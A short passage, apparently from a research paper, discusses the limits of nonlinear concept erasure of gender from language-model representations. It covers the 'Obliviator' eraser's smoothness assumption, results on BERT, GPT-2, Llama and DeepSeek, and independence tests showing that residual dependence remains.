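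The example shows why neither a failed probe nor a low HSIC can certify safety without further assumptions. *Obliviator* explicitly makes one such assumption, that any dependence between representation and concept has a smooth structure, which functions of limited norm can detect. Encryption violates this assumption by design. There is no evident reason why ordinary language models would encrypt gender, and the results on BERT, GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek suggest that nonlinear erasers can remove most of what standard probes find while leaving the vectors useful.

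Those results are consistent with the conjecture, which concerns the worst case and allows good results on particular models. Anyone who relies on a nonlinear eraser needs the smoothness assumption to hold for their model. The independence tests on the tweets show that even under that assumption, and with a kernel that can detect the remaining dependence, current training does not reduce that dependence to zero.
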